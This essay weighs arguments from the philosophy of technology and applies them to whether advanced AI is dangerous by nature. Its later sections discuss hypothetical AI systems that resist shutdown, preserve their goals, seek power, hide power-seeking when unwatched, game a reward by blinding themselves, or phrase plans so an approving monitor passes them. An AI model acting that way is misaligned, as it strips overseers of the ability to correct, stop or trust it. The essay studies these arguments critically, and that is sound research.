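In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner accepts that many technologies are flexible, in that one design can settle a political question differently from another. But he thinks that some technologies require a particular political order, or at least fit it much better than they fit other orders.

Winner's famous example of the flexible kind is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. The planner Robert Moses supposedly had them built too low for buses, to keep poor and black New Yorkers away from the beaches. Other scholars have since disputed the story, partly because the parkways excluded buses anyway. Whatever Moses intended, nothing about bridges required these to be low. Hess quotes Winner's view that technology is itself a kind of legislation. A low bridge can keep people out as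 effectively as a law, without anyone voting on it.

For less flexible technologies, Winner distinguishes a strong claim, that the technology cannot operate without a certain form of authority, from a weak one, that the two merely go well together. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the political scientist Allan Dafoe summarises Winner's argument that nuclear power tends to be authoritarian because it needs central development and strict security, whereas wind and solar power let people run their own supply. Solar power supports only the weak claim, because a household can own its panels but a large company can also cover a desert with them and sell the electricity through a national grid.

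The atomic bomb is Winner's strongest candidate. He argues that because it is so lethal, a centralised and rigid chain of command has to control it. This argument has the right form for a proof of necessity because it gives a reason, which a list of countries that happen to guard their bombs closely would not. A single unauthorised explosion could destroy a city or start a war, and nobody could undo it. An owner who wants to prevent this cannot let everyone who handles the bomb decide when to use it, or put each launch to a vote of the crew.

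Even here the necessity is conditional and limited. It holds only if the bomb's owner wants to prevent unauthorised use, and it leaves open how much control is enough. The United States began to fit its weapons with coded locks in the 1960s, but Britain relied mainly on the discipline of its officers, and for decades its submarine crews could physically launch their missiles without a code from London. Winner claims only that the bomb's own chain of command must be authoritarian, not the whole country, and hopes that democracies can stop this kind of authority from spreading. A country can also escape the requirement by giving up its bombs, as South Africa did when it dismantled its six.

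Winner thinks people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology. Later, past spending and habits make it hard to change course. Dafoe calls this technological momentum and gives the example of American cities, which spread out to suit the car and now can't easily develop dense centres for pedestrians. But he suspects that people exaggerate how often early choices mattered. Electric cars and wind power might have lost to their rivals even with much more early investment, because they were less cost-effective for a long time.

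### Why a contingent design may be hard to avoid

Dafoe has a more general explanation of why people so often end up with designs they did not want. In 2015 he argued that military and economic competition selects some ways of using technology over others. He accepts the old saying that technology only opens a door, but adds in his interview with 80,000 Hours that competition forces people through it. If one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

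Groups try many designs for many reasons. Those whose designs make them richer or stronger tend to grow, and others copy them, so after a long time the advantageous designs are common. This process does not require anyone to want the result, or technology to have a will of its own. People can also look ahead. An aircraft designer tests a wing in a wind tunnel to find its faults without crashing an aeroplane, and a government may modernise its army because it can imagine losing a war.

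This last step makes the theory harder to test, as Dafoe recognises. If a manager automates a factory because he believes that his rivals will otherwise ruin him, we could explain his decision by competition or by his beliefs about competition. To tell these apart, we would have to find out whether firms that ignored the supposed pressure did worse. Noble's evidence is that managers bought numerical control without checking whether it was profitable, so their purchases alone don't show that competition required it.

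Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns (1603–1868). He says that they brought gun-making under central control and paid gunsmiths not to make guns, until the country had lost the technology. That is too strong, because gunsmiths continued to make matchlocks, which farmers used to scare animals from their crops. But the government did restrict firearms and did little to improve them for two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and modern cannon to demand trade. Within about fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and the Meiji government began importing Western technology.

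Japan's choice lasted as long as its isolation did, which Dafoe's theory predicts. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggests that a country on the open steppes of Asia could not have made the same choice for nearly as long. Perry's visit showed that Japan needed ships and guns to match his. However, Japan may not have needed every feature of the factories that made them, because competition selects for results and several designs may produce the same result.

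Dafoe's British example is less convincing. Britain had many small local power stations, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited its traditions of local government, and Dafoe says it adopted a national grid under the pressure of the Second World War. But Parliament created the board that built the grid in 1926. The pressure more likely came from the First World War, which had shown how costly the local systems were when munitions factories needed power.

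In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad give broader evidence for the first part of Dafoe's theory, that rivalry pushes states to adopt technologies. They argue that states adopt new technology faster when they face more competition, because their leaders fear attack or coercion by other countries. This is weaker evidence about which design of a given technology states will choose.

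Dafoe's theory works best over long periods and large areas. A historian who studies one workshop for five years will mostly see people arguing and making decisions, while one who compares civilisations over a thousand years will see patterns that no one intended. Dafoe thinks both can be right, just as the wind explains the ripples on the sea and the moon explains the tides. The theory applies only when the competitors are in contact and the feature affects who wins, so it can explain why armies have guns but not the colour of their parade uniforms. Dafoe also accepts that military competition has declined in modern times, so the pressure may now be weaker.

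Where these conditions hold, a feature can fall between essential and freely chosen. A design can work well without it, so it is not essential, but any competitor that gave it up alone would lose ground to those that kept it. This is a form of conditional necessity, where the condition is competition.

Nineteenth-century match manufacturers used white phosphorus, which was cheap and made matches easy to strike, but its fumes destroyed the jawbones of some workers. In 1898 two French chemists patented a match that used a much safer compound. A strike-anywhere match therefore did not need white phosphorus, but many manufacturers kept using it because a firm that paid for the safer compound risked losing customers to one that did not. The French state monopoly, which had no rivals at home, switched almost at once. Elsewhere the switch mostly came only after governments acted on all firms together.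 Several European countries agreed to a ban in 1906, and the United States taxed white phosphorus matches out of existence a few years later.

American match factories in 1905 could have made matches that weren't poisonous, but an owner's kindness alone wouldn't have solved the problem. Workers needed to demand a law that applied to his competitors as well.

### What a failed alternative proves

If an alternative design worked, the feature it lacked was not necessary for the job it did, even if the design later disappeared. Volvo's teams at Uddevalla built cars without a conveyor, and record-playback machine tools made fairly simple parts without calculated instructions.

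But the alternative could not necessarily have replaced the winner everywhere. Record-playback could not make the air force's wing sections, and cheaper computers might have made it obsolete in small workshops by the 1980s even if firms had sold it widely. Older examples raise a similar doubt. In *No True Scotland*, criticalmaas collects technologies on which premodern societies differed surprisingly, and argues that they should persuade us that more paths were viable than we would naively assume, but also asks how much we can learn from them about the modern era. These examples show what was physically possible, but they are weaker evidence about what could survive today, because many of those societies did not have to compete with anyone who had chosen differently.

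We cannot infer that an alternative was worse from its failure unless we know what test it failed. The matches made with the safer compound were better for the workers but still lost sales. Record-playback was hardly tested in the market. Gisholt designed its version for machinists on the shop floor, but shelved it after Giddings and Lewis, a leading maker of numerical controls, bought the company. General Electric at first advertised a recording option on its popular tape system, then dropped it from the manuals, although the machines could still record. Noble says that small firms never saw the technology, so they cannot have rejected it.

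In a passage that Technology and Society quotes, Winner complains that ideas such as contingency and interpretive flexibility help to reconstruct past choices but "seem distinctly impotent" for the ones we face now. This is fair if the critic can only point out that things might have been different, but less fair if someone builds the alternative while the choice is still open and protects it for long enough to find out how well it works. Numerical control itself needed such protection. In 1955 the only complete machine was in a laboratory at MIT, and just one toolmaker had invested its own money in the idea. The air force then undertook to pay for more than a hundred machines.

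## Arguments that danger follows from what advanced AI is

Some writers argue that a sufficiently capable AI will be dangerous, whoever builds it and for whatever purpose, unless its makers first solve some very hard problems. Like Carnot's reasoning about heat engines, their arguments are meant to apply to every design, including those not yet built. They disagree about which feature of AI makes it dangerous.

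### Goals, intelligence and training

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined a robot whose only goal was to play chess well. He argued that, unless its designers took special care, it would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and collect resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things without being programmed to, because it can't win games when it is turned off and more computing power would help it win more of them. By a "drive" Omohundro means a tendency that appears unless something counteracts it. Drives are therefore dispositions, like water's tendency to freeze, and he attributes them to any system that pursues goals effectively.

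In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent values for its own sake. For example, a highly intelligent machine might have making paperclips as its only final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists preserving oneself, preserving one's goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources.

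The orthogonality thesis is almost the opposite of an essentialist claim, since it denies that intelligence brings any particular goals with it. If it is true, we can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that it ought to be kind. The danger comes from instrumental convergence, which is a claim about agents, roughly systems that have goals and choose means to them. Bostrom and Omohundro therefore both assume goal-directed agency and let the goals vary.

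Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put more weight on training in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Companies train a modern AI by automatically adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, not by writing goals into it, and nobody can simply read its goals off the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks will make it persistently pursue ends that only loosely match what its trainers wanted. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and people then invented sweeteners that supply none. They conclude that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would have equally odd ends and would serve them better by using the world's resources for something other than keeping people alive.

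Their conclusion is conditional. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, quotes Yudkowsky's 2023 prediction that everyone will die if someone builds a superhuman AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances". The book also limits its claim to present techniques and understanding, which leaves open that people might one day learn to build such a system safely.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his reasoning from a podcast interview. He argues that a guarantee of safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. His argument has the same form as Carnot's, but it shows only that nobody can guarantee safety. Nobody can guarantee that a bridge will stand forever either, yet most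 bridges never cause a death. Yampolskiy adds that an existential disaster, unlike a fallen bridge, allows no second attempt, which is a good reason to want a guarantee but doesn't make the disaster likely.

### A theorem about keeping options open

The most exact version of instrumental convergence is mathematical. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice that works much like a one-player board game. The game has a finite number of states, like the squares on a board. In each state the player chooses an action, and each action has fixed probabilities of leading to various next states. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the player got there.

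A reward function gives every state a number of points. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later points count. If γ is 0.5, a point that arrives one step later is worth half as much. A policy assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible discounted total of points. Turner and colleagues write V\*(s, γ) for that highest total starting from state s.

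They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they take many reward functions, work out how well the best policy does under each, and average the results:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average over reward functions R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s), the points for the starting state, because the player is already there and can't affect them. The fraction in front keeps the answer from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

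Suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down for good. If it goes right, it enters a corridor with doors to a workshop, a garden and a library, and must stay forever in whichever one it picks. We know nothing about the robot's goals, so we give each state a number of points drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. We also make the robot very patient, with a discount factor γ close to 1, so almost all that matters is where it ends up.

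At shutdown, the formula reduces to the average of a single random number, which is ½. In the corridor, the robot can pick the best of three random numbers, which averages ¾, so the corridor gives it more power. Going left is optimal only if shutdown has the highest of the four numbers, which is true for a quarter of reward functions. For the rest, the robot should go right.

Patience matters here because if γ were 0, the robot would care only about its next state. It would compare shutdown with the corridor itself, and each would be equally likely to have more points.

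The theorem does not need random numbers. A robot that gets 10 points for shutting down and nothing for any of the rooms goes left. If the 10 points are moved to the workshop, the garden or the library, it goes right, so three of the four possible arrangements favour going right. Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with a suitable structure, at least as many rearrangements of a reward function's points favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the alternative, whatever reward function we start from. This is what they mean when they say that "most" reward functions favour that action.

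In a follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli get a stronger result for a small environment much like the robot's fork, where at least three quarters of the rearrangements make it optimal to avoid the dead end. They suggest that in a game as rich as Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for the player to die immediately.

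The theorem is not true by definition, because seeking power in this sense is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one move leads to a state with a power of ¾ and another to a state with a power of ⅔. The move to the less powerful state is still optimal for two thirds of randomly drawn reward functions, because for most goals the more powerful state is a detour.

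### What the theorem assumes

The proof concerns optimal policies, but real systems rarely find the best policy for anything difficult, and this can reverse the result. Turner and colleagues imagine a state with an astronomical number of actions, exactly two of which lead to valuable places that can't be reached any other way. An agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find those two actions, so a state with fewer but more obvious options would give it more power. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. This requires that changing a system's settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another, which is true of many systems that are far from optimal.

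The environment also needs the right symmetry. The larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one, so that with the states relabeled, the robot can do everything on the right that it could do on the left, and more. The fork meets this condition because shutdown matches any one of the three rooms. Exact copies are rare in messy environments, and Turner and colleagues admit that some of their conditions are hard to satisfy. Their result for agents that care only about average reward over an endless future applies more widely, because it only requires comparing the places where an agent could settle.

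The last assumption, about goals, is that all four arrangements count equally when we say that three of them favour going right. Designers, however, do not choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

Even if all this is granted, the theorem contains nothing about people. Turner and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They also state that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

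### Useful is not the same as likely

In his thesis, Bostrom infers what an agent will probably do from what would be useful to it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, yet he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might fail. Similarly, an AI that wants to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to conquer anything first, because that would slow it down.

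To find out what follows from rationality alone, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between any two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either. But he finds three biases in more complicated choices.

Sia is somewhat more likely to pick actions that leave less to chance, because the value of a gamble is an average over its possible outcomes, and an average of many random numbers is rarely the highest number available. She is also more likely to make choices that give her more choices later, for much the same reason that the robot goes right at the fork. In many situations, she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them, because she can then choose whatever is best by her present standards later on.

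None of these amounts to a drive for survival or power. Gallow gives the example of a choice between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette, after which Sia faces the same choice again if she survives. If she commits to a plan for the whole game, random desires make her more likely to play, because almost all the available plans begin with a round of roulette. Sia's bias is towards the mere possibility of more choices, whereas the robot's corridor had three doors for certain.

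Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false". An action can also remain very unlikely despite a bias towards it. People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably say neither.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even an agent that pursues power may pursue only a little of it. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, because their other values hold them back. Even if power is useful to AI agents, an argument for catastrophe therefore also has to show that many of them would seek it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad thinks nobody has shown this.

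### Does counting goals tell us anything?

Thorstad also challenges the counting itself. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state in the robot's fork with a dormitory of five beds, where the robot can choose any bed but can never leave the room. Five of the eight places where it could end up are now beds, so most arrangements of points favour going left. Thorstad calls his own version Dreamland and fills it with harmless activities such as counting sheep. If the counting argument is sound, he says, we could make AI much safer by telling it about Dreamland.

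A natural reply is that one bed is much like another, so a sensible agent would not treat them as five separate attractions. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but points out that if we have to know which differences an agent cares about before we can count its options, we have given up the method of reasoning from ignorance of its goals. A defender can still say that nearly every goal people would build an AI to pursue concerns the outside world, which the AI can't affect from a dormitory. This seems right to me from ordinary experience, but it is a fact about the goals people choose, not about all possible goals.

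Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on these two acts gives a description of a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do increases the number of wicked ways to rearrange his values without making him any more dangerous. Similarly, the orthogonality thesis is that intelligence could go with almost any goal, which leaves open how often training would produce each one.

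### Power over what?

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the convergence thesis. Tarsney drops the board game and its points and considers any agent that chooses whatever gives it the best expected result. He counts one position as more powerful than another if it makes available every certain outcome and gamble that the other does, and at least one more. An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position expands the agent's options in every direction, as a large sum of money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and may accept some loss or risk to get it.

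This applies fairly well to survival, since an agent that survives could usually do nothing and so bring about whatever would have happened without it. But real choices usually open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can predict every choice in such cases.

Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one of them and gives it equal chances of the other three. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, with a sixth for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster will take the first option and rule out the disaster. If the agent wants only one of the four outcomes, it will do better with the second, which gives it a half chance of that outcome instead of a third. We can't say which option gives more power without knowing how many of the outcomes the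 agent would accept.

The difficulty disappears if the agent could get nearly absolute power, because almost any agent would want the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence is more informative about an AI with a good chance of dominating the world than about one with many rivals of similar strength. In a world like the present one, seeking power is risky and closes off other good things, such as a quiet life. The argument's predictions therefore depend on the agent's surroundings as well as its nature.

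One agent can also gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so polite that they would accept anyone's suggestion. Each has absolute power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. Conflict begins when they want different things and won't give way. An AI's search for power threatens people only if its goals conflict with theirs, so the argument is incomplete without a reason to expect that conflict.

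### What defenders answer

Defenders can reply that a tendency to seek power need not be strong to matter. Tarsney, who does not endorse the whole case for catastrophe, says that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands certainty, but a weaker one to Gallow, who doubts both that random desires would make such behaviour likely and that we should think of an AI's desires as random.

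*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a better answer by explaining how training could produce dangerous goals, rather than relying on random ones. Gaining power often helps a system do its task well, so training that rewards good results may also reward power-seeking. Trainers could penalise any power-seeking they see, but the system might then learn to seek power discreetly or only when it isn't closely watched. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly base their argument on what training selects for, rather than on a random draw from all possible minds.

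Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong. He cites an agent that lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head. But he thinks such examples come from simple systems, and that language models understand people too well to make mistakes of this kind on a catastrophic scale. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a machine that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the mistake, but it is much weaker evidence about what the model would do with real power, because a system can describe what people value without acting on it.

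A separate dispute concerns whether an AI would protect its goals. Gallow finds this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject it in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that rationality about means requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to pursue any goal of its own. One reply in the online discussion of the paper is that people will probably build AIs that judge the future by the values they have now, because humans do roughly this and nobody has a good plan for a very useful AI that doesn't. This may well be correct, but it concerns what people are likely to build and does not answer the claim about rationality.

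### A conditional necessity

The theorem and the replies to it are more compatible than the dispute suggests. If a system chooses effectively, cares about the distant future, has goals that shutdown would frustrate, and does not care enough about people to let them shut it down, it will tend to resist shutdown when it can. This follows from what the system is like, much as a long steel bridge in a variable climate must have some way to expand. One can accept this and still ask whether advanced AI has to have these properties, just as an engineer can ask whether the bridge has to be steel.

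The corresponding question for AI is whether an advanced system has to be this kind of agent. Gallow raises it at the start of his paper and then sets it aside. He asks why Sia could not play chess, write emails, manage someone's money and direct air traffic without wanting to do these things or wanting anything else. Most machines work without desires, and he sees no obvious reason why clever ones should be different.

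Agency also comes in degrees. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* notes that agents differ in how rational they are and how complex their picture of the world is. A system might therefore have enough agency to book a flight but lack the long-term goals that the argument requires.

### Intelligence without an agent

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered an alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thought AI would develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. The work of improving AI would also be divided among services. One might propose a new design and another test it, while people decided what to use. Together these services could do anything a superintelligence could, but no single system would need lasting goals of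 its own. In terms of the theorem, a translation service gains nothing by staying on after it has finished its document.

Drexler claimed that high intelligence does not require a superintelligent agent, not that nobody could build one. Events since then have partly supported him. People use language models for translation, programming and many other tasks by sending separate requests, although he expected more specialised systems than the general models that companies built. But developers also found it easy to turn these models into agents. As Tarsney describes it, a user gives an objective in ordinary language, the model writes a plan, and a surrounding program carries out the plan and reports the results back to the model.

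In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and his colleagues proposed a design called Scientist AI. One part would form theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would give probabilities, so that the system could express doubt where several theories fit the evidence. Its training would reward it for explaining the world, including why people say what they say, and not for pleasing people or achieving results. Bengio and his colleagues suggest that scientists could use it for research, and that it could also estimate how likely an AI agent's proposed action is to cause serious harm, so that the action can be blocked if the risk is too high.

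If this proposal works, even a highly intelligent system need not be an agent. The designers must make sure that the system gains nothing by making its own predictions come true, because otherwise it would have a reason to influence the world. The proposal is also still a research plan. Watt's engine showed that a steam engine could work without reheating its cylinder, but nobody has yet built a non-agentic system that matches the abilities of the best agents. The proposal does give some reason to think that such a system is possible.

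### Would people turn it into an agent anyway?

The usual reply is that people would turn such systems into agents because agents are more useful. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that an AI that only gives advice will lose to one that acts, since it has to wait for a person to read and approve its advice. He added that agents can also become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to make. The argument from power-seeking usually includes a premise of this kind. In the version that Thorstad examines, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith claims that there will be strong incentives to build powerful agents.

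Turning a Scientist AI into an agent need not be difficult. Someone could ask it which action would most probably raise a company's profits, take that action, report the result and ask again. If a short program carries out these steps, the program and the Scientist AI together form an agent, although the Scientist AI alone is not one. Its designers could make it refuse such questions or restrict who may ask them, but those are rules about access, and a competitor might not adopt them.

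This reply is strong, but it changes the claim. Its defenders began by saying that danger follows from what advanced AI is. They now say that people could build advanced AI without agency but will not, because customers and competition will reward those who include it. Competition would make agency necessary in the way that white phosphorus was necessary to a match manufacturer whose competitors still used it. The new claim is also a forecast, which is typical of this debate. Koçak and colleagues compared the reasoning of optimists and pessimists in hundreds of podcast interviews and found that the two groups differed about existential risk mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes.

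The forecast also has to be about the kind of agent that would be dangerous. Customers will pay for a system that can work on a long project without supervision, but nobody wants to buy one that refuses to be turned off. Omohundro would answer that the buyer gets both, because a system determined to finish the project has a reason to stay on until it is done. Whether that is true depends on whether designers can build a system that pursues a long task and still treats obeying an instruction to stop as part of the task.

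## Whether claims about AI survive changes in how it is built

When Omohundro described his chess-playing robot in 2008, no computer could hold a sensible conversation. Engineers have since changed how they build AI more than once, so we can test claims about AI, like claims about technology in general, by checking whether they hold in different periods. If a danger follows from what AI is, the argument for it should still work when engineers build AI differently.

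### Four ways of building AI

From the 1950s to the 1980s, most AI researchers wrote their programs' knowledge and rules by hand. MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to suggest antibiotics for serious infections, and a doctor who doubted its advice could ask which rules it had applied. At that time, "AI" usually meant a program that reasoned in explicit steps.

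The best-known AI systems of the 2010s learned to play games through reinforcement learning. In this method, a program acts and receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that it earns more. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which was also trained on human games, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Many people came to picture AI as an agent with superhuman skill at one narrow task.

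Language models learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, and in the process they pick up a lot about the world and people. With GPT-3, OpenAI showed in 2020 how many tasks one such model could attempt. Developers then trained such models further on people's ratings of their answers, and by 2023 "AI" commonly meant a chatbot.

Since 2024, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason at length and use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. These systems are agents again, but unlike AlphaGo they contain a lot of information about human life before developers train them to pursue a task.

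The periods overlap, since researchers were already training simple neural networks in the 1950s. People also tend to stop calling a method "AI" once it becomes ordinary. Route planners often use a search method that AI researchers developed for a robot in the 1960s, but few drivers would call it AI. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) avoid the problem by defining artificial general intelligence loosely, as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks. Defining AI by ability lets a claim apply to new methods, but gives no reason to think the claim will stay true.

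### Maximising a utility function

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) quotes a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares compared AI to the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse orders the broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares divided an AI into a utility function, which gives better outcomes higher scores, and a process that looks for the action that scores best. The broom did what its utility function rewarded, but the function omitted most of what Mickey cared about.

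The description of AI as an optimiser, which chooses actions by scoring the states of the world they lead to, fits a hand-written planning program well. It fits game-playing agents trained with a reward less well, because the reward belongs to the training process and the trained agent need not contain a copy of it. A language model trained only on text has no score for states of the world. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, point out that such models are not optimisers until somebody trains them to act like optimisers.

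The claim has reappeared in another form. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can represent a cycle. A model choosing at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in these models without anyone writing them in.

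Hägele and colleagues studied models' errors by giving them the same task at least 30 times. They divided the error into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance, even among attempts at the same task. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but often less consistent on hard ones, though the trend on hard questions was noisy.

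The two findings are compatible, because a model could rank outcomes consistently and still make erratic mistakes in pursuing them. The models in *Utility Engineering* answered with a single letter, which doesn't show that they would work to bring about the outcomes they ranked highly. Hägele and colleagues measured scatter as a share of the error, so a model that rarely fails could have a high share of scatter and still pursue a goal very effectively.

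The claim that an AI maximises an explicit utility function therefore does not describe these systems. The claim that replaced it, that training can give a model fairly stable preferences, is different and rests on separate evidence. Stable answers to a questionnaire are not enough to support instrumental convergence, which concerns agents that keep pursuing a goal through a long series of actions. Hägele and colleagues expect unpredictable failures that resemble industrial accidents to be more likely than consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

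### Knowing what people want

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines a device that can make any specified outcome happen. Its owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, so he tells the device to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. However many exceptions he adds, the wish still leaves out something he cares about. Yudkowsky concludes that such a device is safe only if it shares all of its owner's standards of judgement.

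Many readers took this as a prediction that machines would lack common sense. If so, the prediction had failed by 2023, when GPT-4 could easily explain why nobody should blow up a building to rescue a person.

Barnett distinguishes between a machine that understands human values, a function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is, and a machine that cares about human values. He accepts that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues never thought a superintelligence would fail to understand us. But he argues that they expected such a function to be hard to obtain, quoting Soares's 2016 remark that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". GPT-4 could already judge outcomes nearly as well as an ordinary person and report its judgements in plain English. Barnett thinks this should have made them more optimistic, though he does not claim that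 GPT-4 cares about human values.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He thought the complexity of human values mattered because all of it would have to get into the machine's preferences, and a machine can predict a preference without sharing it. A successful fraudster, for example, has to understand what his victims value. Barnett's own quotations give this reply some support. One, from the institute's 2017 research agenda, observes that people who learn why natural selection made sex pleasurable do not give up contraceptives.

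The two sides also disagreed about how much a function that people can consult would help. One participant said that an AI could just as well dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered what was good. Another replied that a stranger would be slow and wouldn't know the context, whereas a language model built into the system could follow the system's reasoning and check every decision. This is an advantage only if the rest of the system acts on the model's answers. A system that merely needs the model's approval might learn to word its plans to sound harmless.

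The claim that machines could not grasp human values has failed, whoever held it. A machine still might not care about those values, but the main reason for thinking so has changed. In 2007 it was that human values are too complicated to write down. A language model already contains a good description of them, so the worry now is what training makes the system pursue.

Much of the new argument rests on Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with evolution, which *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* disputes. Evolution acted on genes, which influence what a brain learns only indirectly, while engineers adjust the whole system and can penalise behaviour they don't want. This difference weakens the analogy but doesn't show that engineers get the motives they intend. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* questions the original conclusion. It argues that an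 AI mainly has to follow instructions safely and reject options that involve going rogue, which leaves more room for error than sharing every human value. On this view, an AI can be safe without meeting the standard of Yudkowsky's safe genie.

### From rewriting code to doing research

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yudkowsky later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" for this process. People could read and edit the programs of the time, so it was natural to imagine a program editing its own code. If the program was good at programming, each new version might be better at making the next, all on the same computer.

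Nobody knows how to improve a trained model by editing its numerical weights by hand, so developers usually make a better model by training a new one, which takes computer chips, data and many experiments. AI now helps with this research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* when such help would be enough for progress to keep accelerating without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

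Their basic loop has two steps. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, and the more capable model helps to find better algorithms. The strength of each step is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 per cent change in another. With some simplifying assumptions, progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

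Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the return to research about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and estimate its response to better algorithms at about 6.5. Each extra point on the index must then raise research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

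On these figures, a tripling of algorithmic efficiency over a year adds about seven points to the index. If each point raised research effort by 15 per cent, seven points would nearly triple it. Improvements in the model would then increase research effort each year by roughly as much as hiring people and buying chips do now.

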